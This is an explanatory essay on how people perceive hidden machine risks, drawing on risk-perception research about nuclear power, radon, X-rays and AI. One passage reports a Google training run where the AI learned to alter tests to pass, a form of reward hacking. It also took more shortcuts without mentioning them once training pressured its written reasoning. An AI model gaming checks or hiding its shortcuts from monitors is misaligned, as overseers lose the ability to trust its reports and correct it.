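# How public perception of hidden machine risks shapes demand for AI oversight

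## What is a hidden machine risk, and what does it mean to misjudge one?

A hidden machine risk is the chance that a machine will harm people through a failure they cannot observe in ordinary use. Passengers cannot inspect the software that brakes a car, and someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't know enough to tell whether the answer is right. People still form opinions about these risks. They act on those opinions as customers and patients, and as citizens when they decide how much outside control of the technology they want.

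Psychologists have studied such opinions since the 1970s, in a field called risk perception. Paul Slovic, one of its founders, argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that regulators need to understand how people think about hazards, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail. Most early work dealt with nuclear power, chemicals and everyday dangers such as driving. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same issues, but its risks are harder to judge because even the companies that build AI systems cannot always observe how those systems fail.

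### Four ways a failure can stay hidden

A latent defect is a fault already present in a machine that has not yet caused a visible failure. An airbag may be faulty for ten years without the car's owner suspecting it, because the car has never crashed. A silent error happens in front of the user, who does not notice it. For example, a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a tax return in a fluent sentence, and the user copies it into a calendar. In a concealed failure, the maker or operator has found the fault but hides it from others, as when a company learns from returned heaters that the model overheats and keeps selling it without a warning. Statistical harm cannot be detected from any single case. If a new program for reading X-rays missed slightly more tumours than the doctors it replaced, each missed tumour would look like ordinary bad luck, and only a comparison across thousands of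 patients would reveal the difference.

These categories overlap. A latent defect becomes a concealed failure when an engineer finds it and the company decides not to disclose it. The distinction is still useful in practice because different people can detect each kind of risk. Disclosure rules can reveal a concealed failure, but not a defect that the maker has not found. A user can catch a silent error by checking, though this takes time. Someone can detect statistical harm only by pooling the records of many users and comparing them with something else.

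Much of the evidence on how people judge such failures comes from cars, and researchers sort automated cars by a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE, defines the scale, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains it in plain language. In a Level 2 car (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road and remains fully responsible. A Level 4 vehicle (a driverless vehicle) needs no human driver while its system is engaged, but it drives itself only within limited service areas.

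SAE assigns the level to the feature in use, so the same car may run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 in a side street. It also defines the driver by role, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The driver of a Level 2 car is therefore responsible for catching a hidden failure, while a passenger in a Level 4 vehicle has no such responsibility and would have no means of catching one.

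### Perceived risk and the measured rate

Perceived risk is how risky people say something is, or show by their behaviour that they think it is, as distinct from its measured rate of harm. In the late 1970s, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the two for 30 activities and technologies in *Rating the Risks*. They asked members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students, members of the Active Club and a panel of experts to rank the items from least to most risky. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times the risk of the lowest-ranked item. The researchers then collected the best technical estimates of how many people each item killed in a year.

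The experts' ratings followed the death figures so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay groups' ratings followed those figures only moderately. This gap alone is not enough to show that the public misjudged the risks.

People underweight a possible failure when they give it less influence on a judgement than its probability and severity warrant, and overweight it when they give it more. Applying either term requires an estimate of how much influence is warranted. Suppose repair records show that a fault in braking software affects one car in 10,000. An owner who believes it affects one in 100 overestimates the rate by a factor of a hundred, and anyone with the records can demonstrate the error. Without the records, a critic can say only that the owner worries more than the critic does.

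To measure a failure rate, someone has to divide the number of failures by an exposure figure, such as miles, uses or patients. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system of Level 3 or above was in use. A count of fifty reported crashes is not enough to tell whether a fleet is dangerous or just large. A crash rate for Level 2 driving is also misleading if the total includes miles that the owner drove with the system off.

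When nobody has a good estimate of how often a harm occurs, researchers often judge public perception against expert opinion. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that people cannot see or smell, at the top of 31 environmental problems, together with workers' exposure to chemicals. Opinion polls from about the same time put chemical waste and water pollution at the top and indoor air pollution far lower. The public was probably underweighting an invisible hazard, but the comparison is between two rankings, and a ranking can reflect what people think deserves attention as well as how much harm they expect.

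Suppose a second car owner knows the true figure, one in 10,000, and still wants the manufacturer to recall every car. Perhaps she objects that nobody asked her before installing the software. She may think it unfair that the company saves money while drivers bear the risk, or she may fear that one bad update could disable every car of that model at once. None of these objections is a mistake about probability, so telling her the rate again will not change her mind. Consent, fairness and avoiding catastrophe are respectable reasons to want more safety than the rate alone would suggest.

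Real cases often mix the two, and nuclear power is the classic example. The League members and students in *Rating the Risks* ranked it the riskiest of 30 items, while the experts judged it much less risky. Yet *Rating the Risks* also found that strong opponents of nuclear power believed it killed very few people in an average year and were worried about a disastrous year instead. Respondents estimated how many people died in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Multiplying the two answers showed that almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a year with 100 reactors running.

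Many respondents imagined a nuclear accident at least thirty times deadlier than the official worst case. That belief can be checked only roughly, because the official figure left out later cancers and was inferred rather than counted from past accidents. But the size of the imagined accident cannot by itself explain why a respondent would rank nuclear power as riskier than motorcycles and handguns. At odds of two million to one, an accident that killed 100,000 people would add an average of one death every twenty years. The respondent must also have thought the accident far more likely than that, or regarded 100,000 deaths at once as much worse than the same number spread over time. Better evidence might correct an inflated probability, but it would not change an aversion to mass death. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death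 figures to this potential for disaster, but that does not establish how much of the gap was error.

Choices alone seldom reveal which of these is at work, and a person can also state the right probability but act as if it were larger. Researchers can partly distinguish the explanations by asking people for a number, telling them the measured rate and seeing whether their demands change, or by holding the rate fixed while varying whether the people at risk agreed to it. A study that records only how worried people are cannot support a claim of bias. A National Academies guide to risk controversies rejects the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk as misconceived, but even someone who accepts that view needs a probability for comparison before saying that anyone has misjudged it.

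### Why AI is the hard case

Slovic and his colleagues found death estimates of very uneven quality for 25 of their 30 items. They had counts of known victims for commercial aviation and handguns, but the estimates for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants relied on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. They found no estimate for food colouring.

AI failures spread over the same range. Crashes of driverless vehicles can be counted, and with enough miles they yield a rate. A chatbot's error rate is harder to measure. Testers can count wrong answers on a fixed set of questions, but the result depends on which questions they choose, and users do not report errors they fail to notice. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate the chance that an advanced AI system will one day escape its operators' control and do great damage, and specialists disagree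 widely about it. Someone who says that the public overestimates the danger of AI may therefore be able to show this for one kind of failure but not for another.

Even the tools developers use to check their own models can mislead them, as a training run at Google illustrates. Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, partly by setting it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. Sometimes a shortcut scores well, which engineers call reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to repair software might alter the test that checks the repair and earn full marks with the fault still in place. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read that text for signs of trouble because it often includes a plan to take a shortcut.

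*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to the model's safety and security. As part of that work, Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, so anyone who followed the reasoning alone would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. But the features of the finished solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's central passage on this in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

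If 26% more of the telltale features meant 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were roughly 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while open talk of shortcuts fell by more than half. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the written reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and was not part of any production model, and the engineers inferred hacking from associated features, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the products people use.

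The written reasoning was a useful gauge of shortcuts as long as training put no pressure on it. Once training did, fewer signs of shortcuts could mean either that the model was taking fewer or that they no longer showed in the text, and nobody could tell which from the text alone. Google's engineers found out because they could also check the solutions. Most users see only a confident answer, a tidy explanation and no visible mistakes. They can't tell a system that has improved from one that has merely stopped showing its faults, so they would have the same grounds for growing confidence in either.

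A risk may also be hidden because the test that would reveal it does not exist yet. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which affects how far engineers can rely on reading that reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability had not been invented. The public could hardly have misjudged the risk in a strict sense, since there was no measurement to compare its beliefs against.

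### What counts as demand for oversight

Demand for oversight is support for outside control of a technology, such as compulsory testing before sale or a regulator with the power to order recalls. Its weakest form is a survey answer, which takes seconds and commits the respondent to nothing. Even someone who had never thought about AI before the pollster called can say they favour regulating it. A vote has consequences, but it is hard to interpret as demand for AI oversight because it also reflects views on taxes, schools and other issues. Filing a complaint with a regulator takes some effort and concerns a particular fault. Sustained pressure, as when the families of crash victims lobby legislators for years, takes the most effort and is the hardest for politicians to ignore.

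Hidden failures affect these forms unequally. People can tell a pollster that they fear something that has never happened, but they usually complain only after noticing that something has gone wrong. Most people affected by silent errors or statistical harm see nothing to complain about, and a concealed failure draws few complaints while it stays hidden. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that a machine is safe or that its faults are well hidden. High support for regulation in a survey is also imperfect evidence, because respondents have not had to give up any money or convenience to get the oversight they favour.

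## Does being unable to see a hazard make people fear it?

According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a hazard frightens people more when it is hard to understand, and even more when it is invisible. If that were generally true, hidden machine failures would create strong demand for oversight without any campaigning. But indoor radon doesn't fit this well, because the public seemed far less concerned about this invisible gas than experts were.

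Decades of studies in which people rate hazards suggest that being unable to see a hazard does little by itself to make people fear it or want it controlled. People want strict regulation mainly for hazards they dread. Whether they understand a hazard seems to matter more after an accident, because a poorly understood accident leaves them wondering what else could go wrong.

### How the psychometric method works

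Most of this evidence comes from the psychometric method, which Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues applied to technological risks in 1978. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses rated how risky 30 activities and technologies were and scored each one from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Four concerned the harm: whether it is immediate or delayed, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people dread it or can think about it calmly. The other five were how new the risk is, how well scientists understand it, how well the people exposed understand it, whether people take it on voluntarily, and whether skill or care can prevent it.

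The researchers then averaged the scores, which gave them a table of 30 hazards by nine qualities. Many of the columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people take on voluntarily, for instance, also tend to seem controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such a pattern. With two dimensions, it treats a hazard's score on any one quality, measured from the average, as roughly a weighted sum:

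score ≈ (a × dread) + (b × unknown)

Here "dread" and "unknown" are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions. The weights a and b, called loadings, measure how closely that quality follows each dimension, much like correlations. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. In their data, killing many people at once had a loading of 0.85 on dread and −0.18 on unknown risk. Being poorly understood by the people exposed had a loading of 0.03 on dread and 0.98 on unknown risk. Together, the two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the table, compared with 80% in 1978.

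None of the nine questions asked whether people could observe the harm. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk*, counted unobservable effects as part of unknown risk, along with newness, delay and poor understanding. But a new drug with obvious side effects could also score high on unknown risk, so a high score cannot show that people were afraid specifically because they couldn't see the hazard.

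### Dread and the demand for regulation

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that a hazard's position on the two dimensions predicts fairly well how risky lay people think it is and how they want it regulated. Dread matters most. The more people dread a hazard, the more they want its risk reduced and the more they favour strict regulation. In *Rating the Risks*, by contrast, experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

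Fox-Glassman and Weber estimated the effects of dread and unknown risk separately and found that they ran in opposite directions. On a scale where the average hazard scored about 35, perceived risk was about 4.4 points higher for each additional unit of dread and about 4.5 points *lower* for each additional unit of unknown risk. Smoking and handguns help explain why, since people understand them well and consider them very dangerous. Food colouring is less well understood, but few people worry about it. Other writers often treat both dimensions as having the same effect. The review *High impact low probability events*, for example, describes rare disasters that combine high dread with high unknown risk as highly threatening to the public.

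This result may not apply to a technology whose own makers cannot explain its failures, because the study included nothing comparable. Participants thought that scientists understood every hazard on the list fairly well. Even food colouring, the least understood, scored only 3.2 out of 7, where 1 meant "known precisely". The qualities that make up unknown risk may also have opposing effects on how risky a hazard seems. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine qualities separately in a model, newer hazards seemed riskier, but so did hazards that the people exposed understood well. These estimates are fragile because the nine qualities overlap and the study covered only 30 hazards. The same model also implied that controllable hazards seem riskier, which is the reverse of the usual account.

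Perceived risk did not always lead to demand for control either. In 1978, the hazards people rated riskiest tended to be those they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in two groups of participants. In 2013, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance in a comparison of 30 hazards. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average asked for almost no reduction in that risk. The 2013 participants were more diverse, and many of the hazards had become safer, so it is hard to tell whether the weaker correlations reflect a change in attitudes or a different sample.

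All these figures compare hazards using averages over many people. They can show that people dread nuclear power more than bicycles and also rate it riskier, but not that the people who dread nuclear power most are the ones who rate it riskiest. Slovic and colleagues checked this by reanalysing the ratings of 95 lay people, one hazard at a time. People who thought a mishap more likely to be fatal tended to rate the hazard as riskier, with a correlation of at least 0.2 for 22 of the 30 hazards. The correlation with dread reached that level for 13. Newness, delay and the two measures of knowledge had essentially no relationship with perceived risk, so someone who thought a hazard poorly understood was no more likely than anyone else to think it dangerous. Careless answers can weaken correlations of this kind, as can broad agreement within the group.

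The link between perceived risk and wanting the risk reduced still held across people, but the correlation averaged 0.43, compared with 0.81 across hazards. A separate survey of 367 people about nuclear power, which deliberately included both environmentalists and nuclear engineers, found many of the same patterns as the studies that compared hazards.

More recent studies also cast doubt on whether there are always two dimensions. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, as did being unknown to scientists and being unknown to the public. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in two cases. In *Credible Threat*, a study of coronavirus and climate change, questions about how well people understood climate change grouped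 with dread rather than forming a separate factor. If control and consent can separate from dread, people might demand oversight of a machine they are forced to use even when nobody expects a catastrophe.

### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

Unknown risk has a clearer effect when people judge accidents. Analysts used to estimate the societal impact of an accident from the number of people it killed, often with a formula such as N^α, where N is the number of deaths. If α is greater than 1, one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. With α at 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts ten times as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* rejects all such formulas, partly because accidents also have signal value, which is how far people take one accident as a sign that worse may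 follow.

Slovic and colleagues describe two tests of the idea. In one, 21 women rated ten invented accidents that differed in how much they revealed about the danger of the activity. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, because everyone already knows that ice is slippery. A crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model reveals something about every car of that model. The women's ratings of suffering and grief depended on how many people died. Their ratings of how worrying the accident was, and of how much effort society should put into preventing another, depended instead on how informative it was.

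In the other test, 78 students rated how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society, for each of 30 hazards. This rating, called signal value, had a correlation of 0.58 with dread and 0.71 with unknown risk. The two together had a correlation of 0.92 with signal value, which is almost exactly what we would expect if they contributed independently (√(0.58² + 0.71²) ≈ 0.92). If so, unknown risk accounts for about half of the differences in signal value between hazards, and dread for about a third.

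A hazard that people don't understand may cause little concern for years, then a great deal after one minor accident. Slovic and colleagues explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant this way. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and higher costs across the nuclear industry.

Fear after an accident can be reasonable. If the steering in one car fails because of its design, every owner of that model learns that their own car has the same flaw. The same applies to a software fault in a fleet that runs identical code. People give the accident too much weight only if they conclude more than it supports, for example that all new cars are unsafe.

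### Why people feared nuclear power and ignored radon

Nuclear power and radon both expose people to radiation they cannot see, so invisibility cannot explain why the public feared nuclear power and neglected radon. People may have neglected radon because it is natural, because no company put it under their houses, or because it evokes less dread. Another possible reason is that radon gives no visible warning, whereas nuclear plants have cooling towers and sirens, and their accidents appear on the news.

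Medical X-rays help separate these explanations because they are invisible radiation from a man-made source. The ratings Fox-Glassman and Weber collected allow a direct comparison.

| Average rating | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 20 |
| How many times safer it should be | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Unknown to those exposed (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Unknown to science (1–7) | 2.5 | 2.3 |
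| Harm is delayed (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Kills many at once (1–7) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded (1–7) | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Likely to be fatal (1–7) | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Controllable (1–7) | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Participants thought people understood nuclear power and X-rays about equally well, and they considered the harm from X-rays more delayed. Yet they wanted nuclear power to be two and a half times safer and would have accepted slightly more risk from X-rays. Their ratings of the two hazards differed greatly on catastrophe, dread and fatality, and less on control. *Rating the Risks* had found a similar contrast in the 1970s, when nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality and X-rays did not.

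X-rays also count against some of the other explanations. They come from a machine, so an artificial source is not enough to cause fear. A patient can blame the hospital for an overdose, so having someone to blame is not enough. Visible warnings are not enough either, since X-ray rooms have warning signs and lead aprons. Usefulness does not explain why people fear X-rays less than nuclear power, because participants rated nuclear power as more beneficial to society, though patients benefit from X-rays personally.

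Radon was not among the 30 hazards, so we can only infer where it falls on the two dimensions. It causes lung cancer, and cancer is among the most dreaded illnesses, so a frightening outcome is evidently not enough to make people fear a hazard. Radon kills people one at a time, over many years, and householders can test for it and ventilate their homes. This fits the explanation that fear depends on a hazard's potential for catastrophe and on how much control people have over it.

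Radon's natural origin, the absence of anyone to blame and the lack of visible warnings may have lowered concern further. Because radon has all of these features, comparing it with nuclear power cannot show which mattered most. The lack of accidents probably mattered somewhat, because a death from radon looks like any other death from lung cancer and people have no event to take as a signal. Having no one to blame may reduce demand for regulation more than it reduces fear, because even if people worry about radon, there is no company to regulate.

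Nuclear power may also have suffered from its association with nuclear weapons. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky speculated that this association might fuel much of the public debate. But Slovic and colleagues note that people in another study judged nuclear power to be quite similar to other ways of generating electricity.

### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that rating studies neglect the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Trust is one reason to take the objection seriously. Someone who cannot inspect a reactor can still judge the company that runs it and the agency that checks it, and the reactor seems safer if both seem competent and honest.

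Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested whether people rely on trust when they know little about a hazard. When people lacked knowledge, those who trusted the authorities responsible for the hazard saw less risk and more benefit. Trust was not significantly related to either judgment when people felt well informed. The evidence is correlational, and some people may distrust an authority because they already fear the hazard it manages. But the difference between familiar and unfamiliar hazards is what one would expect if people use trust in place of knowledge.

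Relying on trust is often sensible, since few people have time to learn reactor physics before forming a view. It works less well for hidden failures. An honest manufacturer can sell a machine with a defect that its engineers have not found, and its good reputation would then lead customers to underestimate the risk. A distrusted company may make a safe product that people do not believe is safe. Two people who know equally little about a machine can therefore misjudge it in opposite directions, depending on what they think of its maker.

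### How people rate AI

Researchers now use the psychometric method on far more hazards than the original 30. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* describes a collection of ratings covering 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception*, by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), looked at AI in more detail, comparing the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely, risky, useful and positive each development seemed, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

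The public gave an average of 35 for risk and −5 for usefulness, while the experts gave 19 and 15. These differences are modest compared with the variation within each group. Whether someone was an expert accounted for about 6% of the variation in the four ratings combined. The experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 against 51 for the public, and more than three quarters of them were men. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that older people in the same public sample saw more risk in AI, so age could explain part of the gap.

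The public thought it much more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, while the experts thought it much more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people. Such favouritism usually shows up only in statistics, because an applicant rejected by a biased program sees only their own rejection. This is one item out of 71, but it fits the pattern for radon and nuclear power, in which the public worried less than experts about a harm that is spread thinly and hard to notice.

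Perceived usefulness influenced people's overall view of AI more than perceived risk did. Among members of the public who rated AI equally useful, those who rated it ten points riskier tended to view it 3.6 points more negatively. A usefulness rating ten points higher went with a view 7 points more positive. For the experts, usefulness had about three times the weight of risk. The wording may explain part of this, because "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, and the public's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.87. Brauner and colleagues asked how people felt about each development, not whether anyone should control it. A person can think AI very useful and still want strict testing, just as people value medicines and expect regulators to check them.

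Dolan reports that when the researchers asked about governance, 45% of the public chose human control and oversight as the most important aim. Because people were choosing among priorities, this figure does not measure how much oversight they want.

Ratings can also predict behaviour poorly. Participants disliked the prospect of an AI that knew everything about them, but Philipp Brauner, who led the research, pointed out to Dolan that many people freely share personal details with chatbots. In the survey, participants had to imagine that they had already lost their privacy, whereas someone who types a question into a chatbot gets a useful answer and usually sees no harm.

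## Why does a rare failure loom large when read about and vanish in daily use?

People dislike an all-knowing AI in surveys but confide in chatbots, and experiments with small money gambles show a similar contrast. People who read the probability of a rare outcome tend to choose as if it were more likely than stated, while people who learn about it by trying the gamble repeatedly tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. This difference, called the description-experience gap, is the main explanation for why one person overweights a machine failure that another underweights.

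Suppose a hospital's dictation software writes the wrong drug dose once in every 1,000 notes. A patient reads that figure in a newspaper. A doctor has never seen the figure but has dictated 200 notes, and we assume for now that she spots every wrong dose.

### Reading about a one-in-a-thousand failure

Prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between risks, says that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles and sure amounts of money. They used this function:

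w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability and g sets how far the weight departs from it. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For the patient, p is 0.001 and g is 0.69:

w(0.001) ≈ 0.00851 / (0.00851 + 0.99931)^1.449 ≈ 0.0084

The patient would therefore act as if the software failed about eight times in 1,000 notes. He might still give the right figure if asked, because researchers infer the weight from choices, and it need not match what a person believes.

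The eightfold figure is an extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman describe their function as a good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and at 5% it gives a weight of about 11%, roughly double the actual probability. The lowest probability they tested was 1%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, when the average loss was $4. A 1% chance of losing $200 was treated as equivalent to losing $3, when the average loss was $2. So the students overweighted both losses, but the larger one by much more.

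People may ignore very small probabilities altogether. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes insurance experiments in which people paid little or nothing to cover risks below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss above it. In another study he cites, researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was one in four million per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. A failure that people only read about can therefore also have no effect on their decisions.

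### Learning from 200 uses

The chance that the doctor's 200 notes contain no wrong dose is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Among 100 doctors with 200 notes each, about 82 would have seen no wrong dose, 16 would have seen one and two would have seen more. A doctor who has seen one has observed a rate of 1 in 200, five times the true rate. Regular use therefore leads most doctors to underestimate the risk and a few to overestimate it. Half the doctors would have seen a wrong dose only after almost 700 notes each.

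*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how people choose after learning in this way. The researchers gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles, drawn from a set of six. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

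One of the choices closely resembles a machine failure. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across all six choices, the average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points.

Students clicked a median of only 15 times per choice, and 78% of the time they saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the choice just described, 12 of the 25 students who learned by clicking saw it less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the risk. Only six of the other 13 did. Recent clicks also mattered more than early ones, since the second half of what students saw predicted 75% of their final choices and the first half predicted 59%. If the same is true over months of use, a doctor who saw a wrong dose in January may give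 it little weight by June.

Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and about 7.5 points when both were risky.

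Only some decisions about machines include an option with a nearly certain outcome. The doctor can check every dose, which takes a few seconds each time, or trust the software and occasionally suffer a serious error. Her choice resembles the gambles with the large gap. Someone choosing between a driverless taxi and their own car risks a rare crash either way, so the experiments suggest a smaller gap.

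Part of the gap is sampling error, meaning the outcomes people happen to see differ from the true odds. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recount Fox and Hadar's argument that sampling error explains the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues agree that it is the largest cause. When people chose how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

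But sampling error does not explain the whole gap. Studies that reduced or eliminated this error still found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also looked at trials in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities. The gap remained in five of the six choices that had enough data to examine separately. We can't calculate sampling error's share of the gap from these results, because the 14.8-point average and the overall average come from different studies.

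The evidence is also mixed on whether people underweight a rare event once they have seen it. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. The safest explanation for the doctor's confidence is therefore that she has probably never seen the software fail. Her 200 correct notes make a failure rate of 1 in 20 very unlikely. But even at a rate of 1 in 100, she would have had a 13% chance of seeing no failures, so she would be wrong to conclude that the software does not fail.

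### Vivid cases and strong emotions

A newspaper is more likely to describe one patient who received the wrong dose than to report a rate of 1 in 1,000. Without a stated probability, the weighting function has no input, so reactions to news probably depend more on availability and probability neglect.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A patient who remembers a story about a child given ten times the right dose may guess that the software gets one note in 50 wrong. Sunstein notes that more people hold earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and fewer do as memories fade. Availability can also make people underestimate a risk. A doctor who easily recalls correct notes and no wrong ones may guess that the error rate is close to zero.

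Probability neglect is Sunstein's term for what happens when people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He argues that it is especially strong when the outcome arouses intense emotion. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offers were:

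| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay much more to avoid a likely penalty than an unlikely one, but only slightly more to avoid a likely shock than an unlikely one. Sunstein's experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average offer was 173% higher if he described the cancer plainly and 81% higher if he described it in gruesome terms, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. Even with the plain description, offers rose far less than tenfold, so emotion cannot be the only reason people respond weakly to probability.

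One way to distinguish these processes is to ask the patient to estimate the failure rate and then change the true rate. If availability is at work, his estimate is wrong and good data could correct it. If he only overweights the probability, his estimate is right. Suppose an update reduces failures to 1 in 10,000. If he overweights the probability, his decision weight would fall about fivefold, to 0.0017, based on extrapolating the weighting function again. If he neglects probability, the update would barely change what he demands. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that people who neglect probability will give up too much to reduce a risk of 0.001 to zero. In practice the processes are hard to separate, as Sunstein acknowledges for availability and neglect, and one frightening news story may trigger both.

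Sunstein sees probability neglect as irrational, and as a large part of why the public worries more than experts about hazards such as nuclear power. He cites studies in which people found radiation from nuclear waste much more threatening than radon, even when the stated risk was identical. But they may have been objecting to a company imposing the risk, which is not a mistake about probability. Better evidence of neglect from the same research is that, in the situation designed to provoke outrage, people responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000.

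### What the gap predicts for machines

These findings suggest that people who know a machine only from the news tend to overreact to its rare failures, while regular users tend to underreact. The same person can do both, for example by fearing driverless cars while trusting a chatbot. This difference may help explain why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, and why drivers stop watching the road after driver assistance has worked well for months.

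These predictions depend on how closely real use resembles the experiments. Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, point out that most experiments use a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options after seeing samples of numbers. In the button experiments, every click also showed its true result, which users of real machines often don't see.

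Silent errors are the clearest problem. Suppose the doctor notices only one wrong dose in ten. After 200 notes, the chance that she has noticed no errors is 98%, rather than the 82% it would be if she caught every error. After 2,000 notes, it is still 82%, rather than 14%. She also counts each unnoticed error as a success, so if she notices none, further use makes her more confident but no better informed.

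Latent defects cause a different problem because the odds of failure can change, whereas in the experiments they stayed the same from one click to the next. The dictation software might fail only on the name of a newly approved drug, in which case users could learn almost nothing about the danger from 200 correct notes about older drugs. A software update could also change the failure rate overnight.

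The simple contrast between outsiders and users also leaves out people who have both read about a failure and used the machine. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents can read that figure. Doctors know it too, but they have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure, so they may worry less. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. Wulff and colleagues cite studies in which people often made better choices when they had both a description and experience, which suggests that each can correct for the other.

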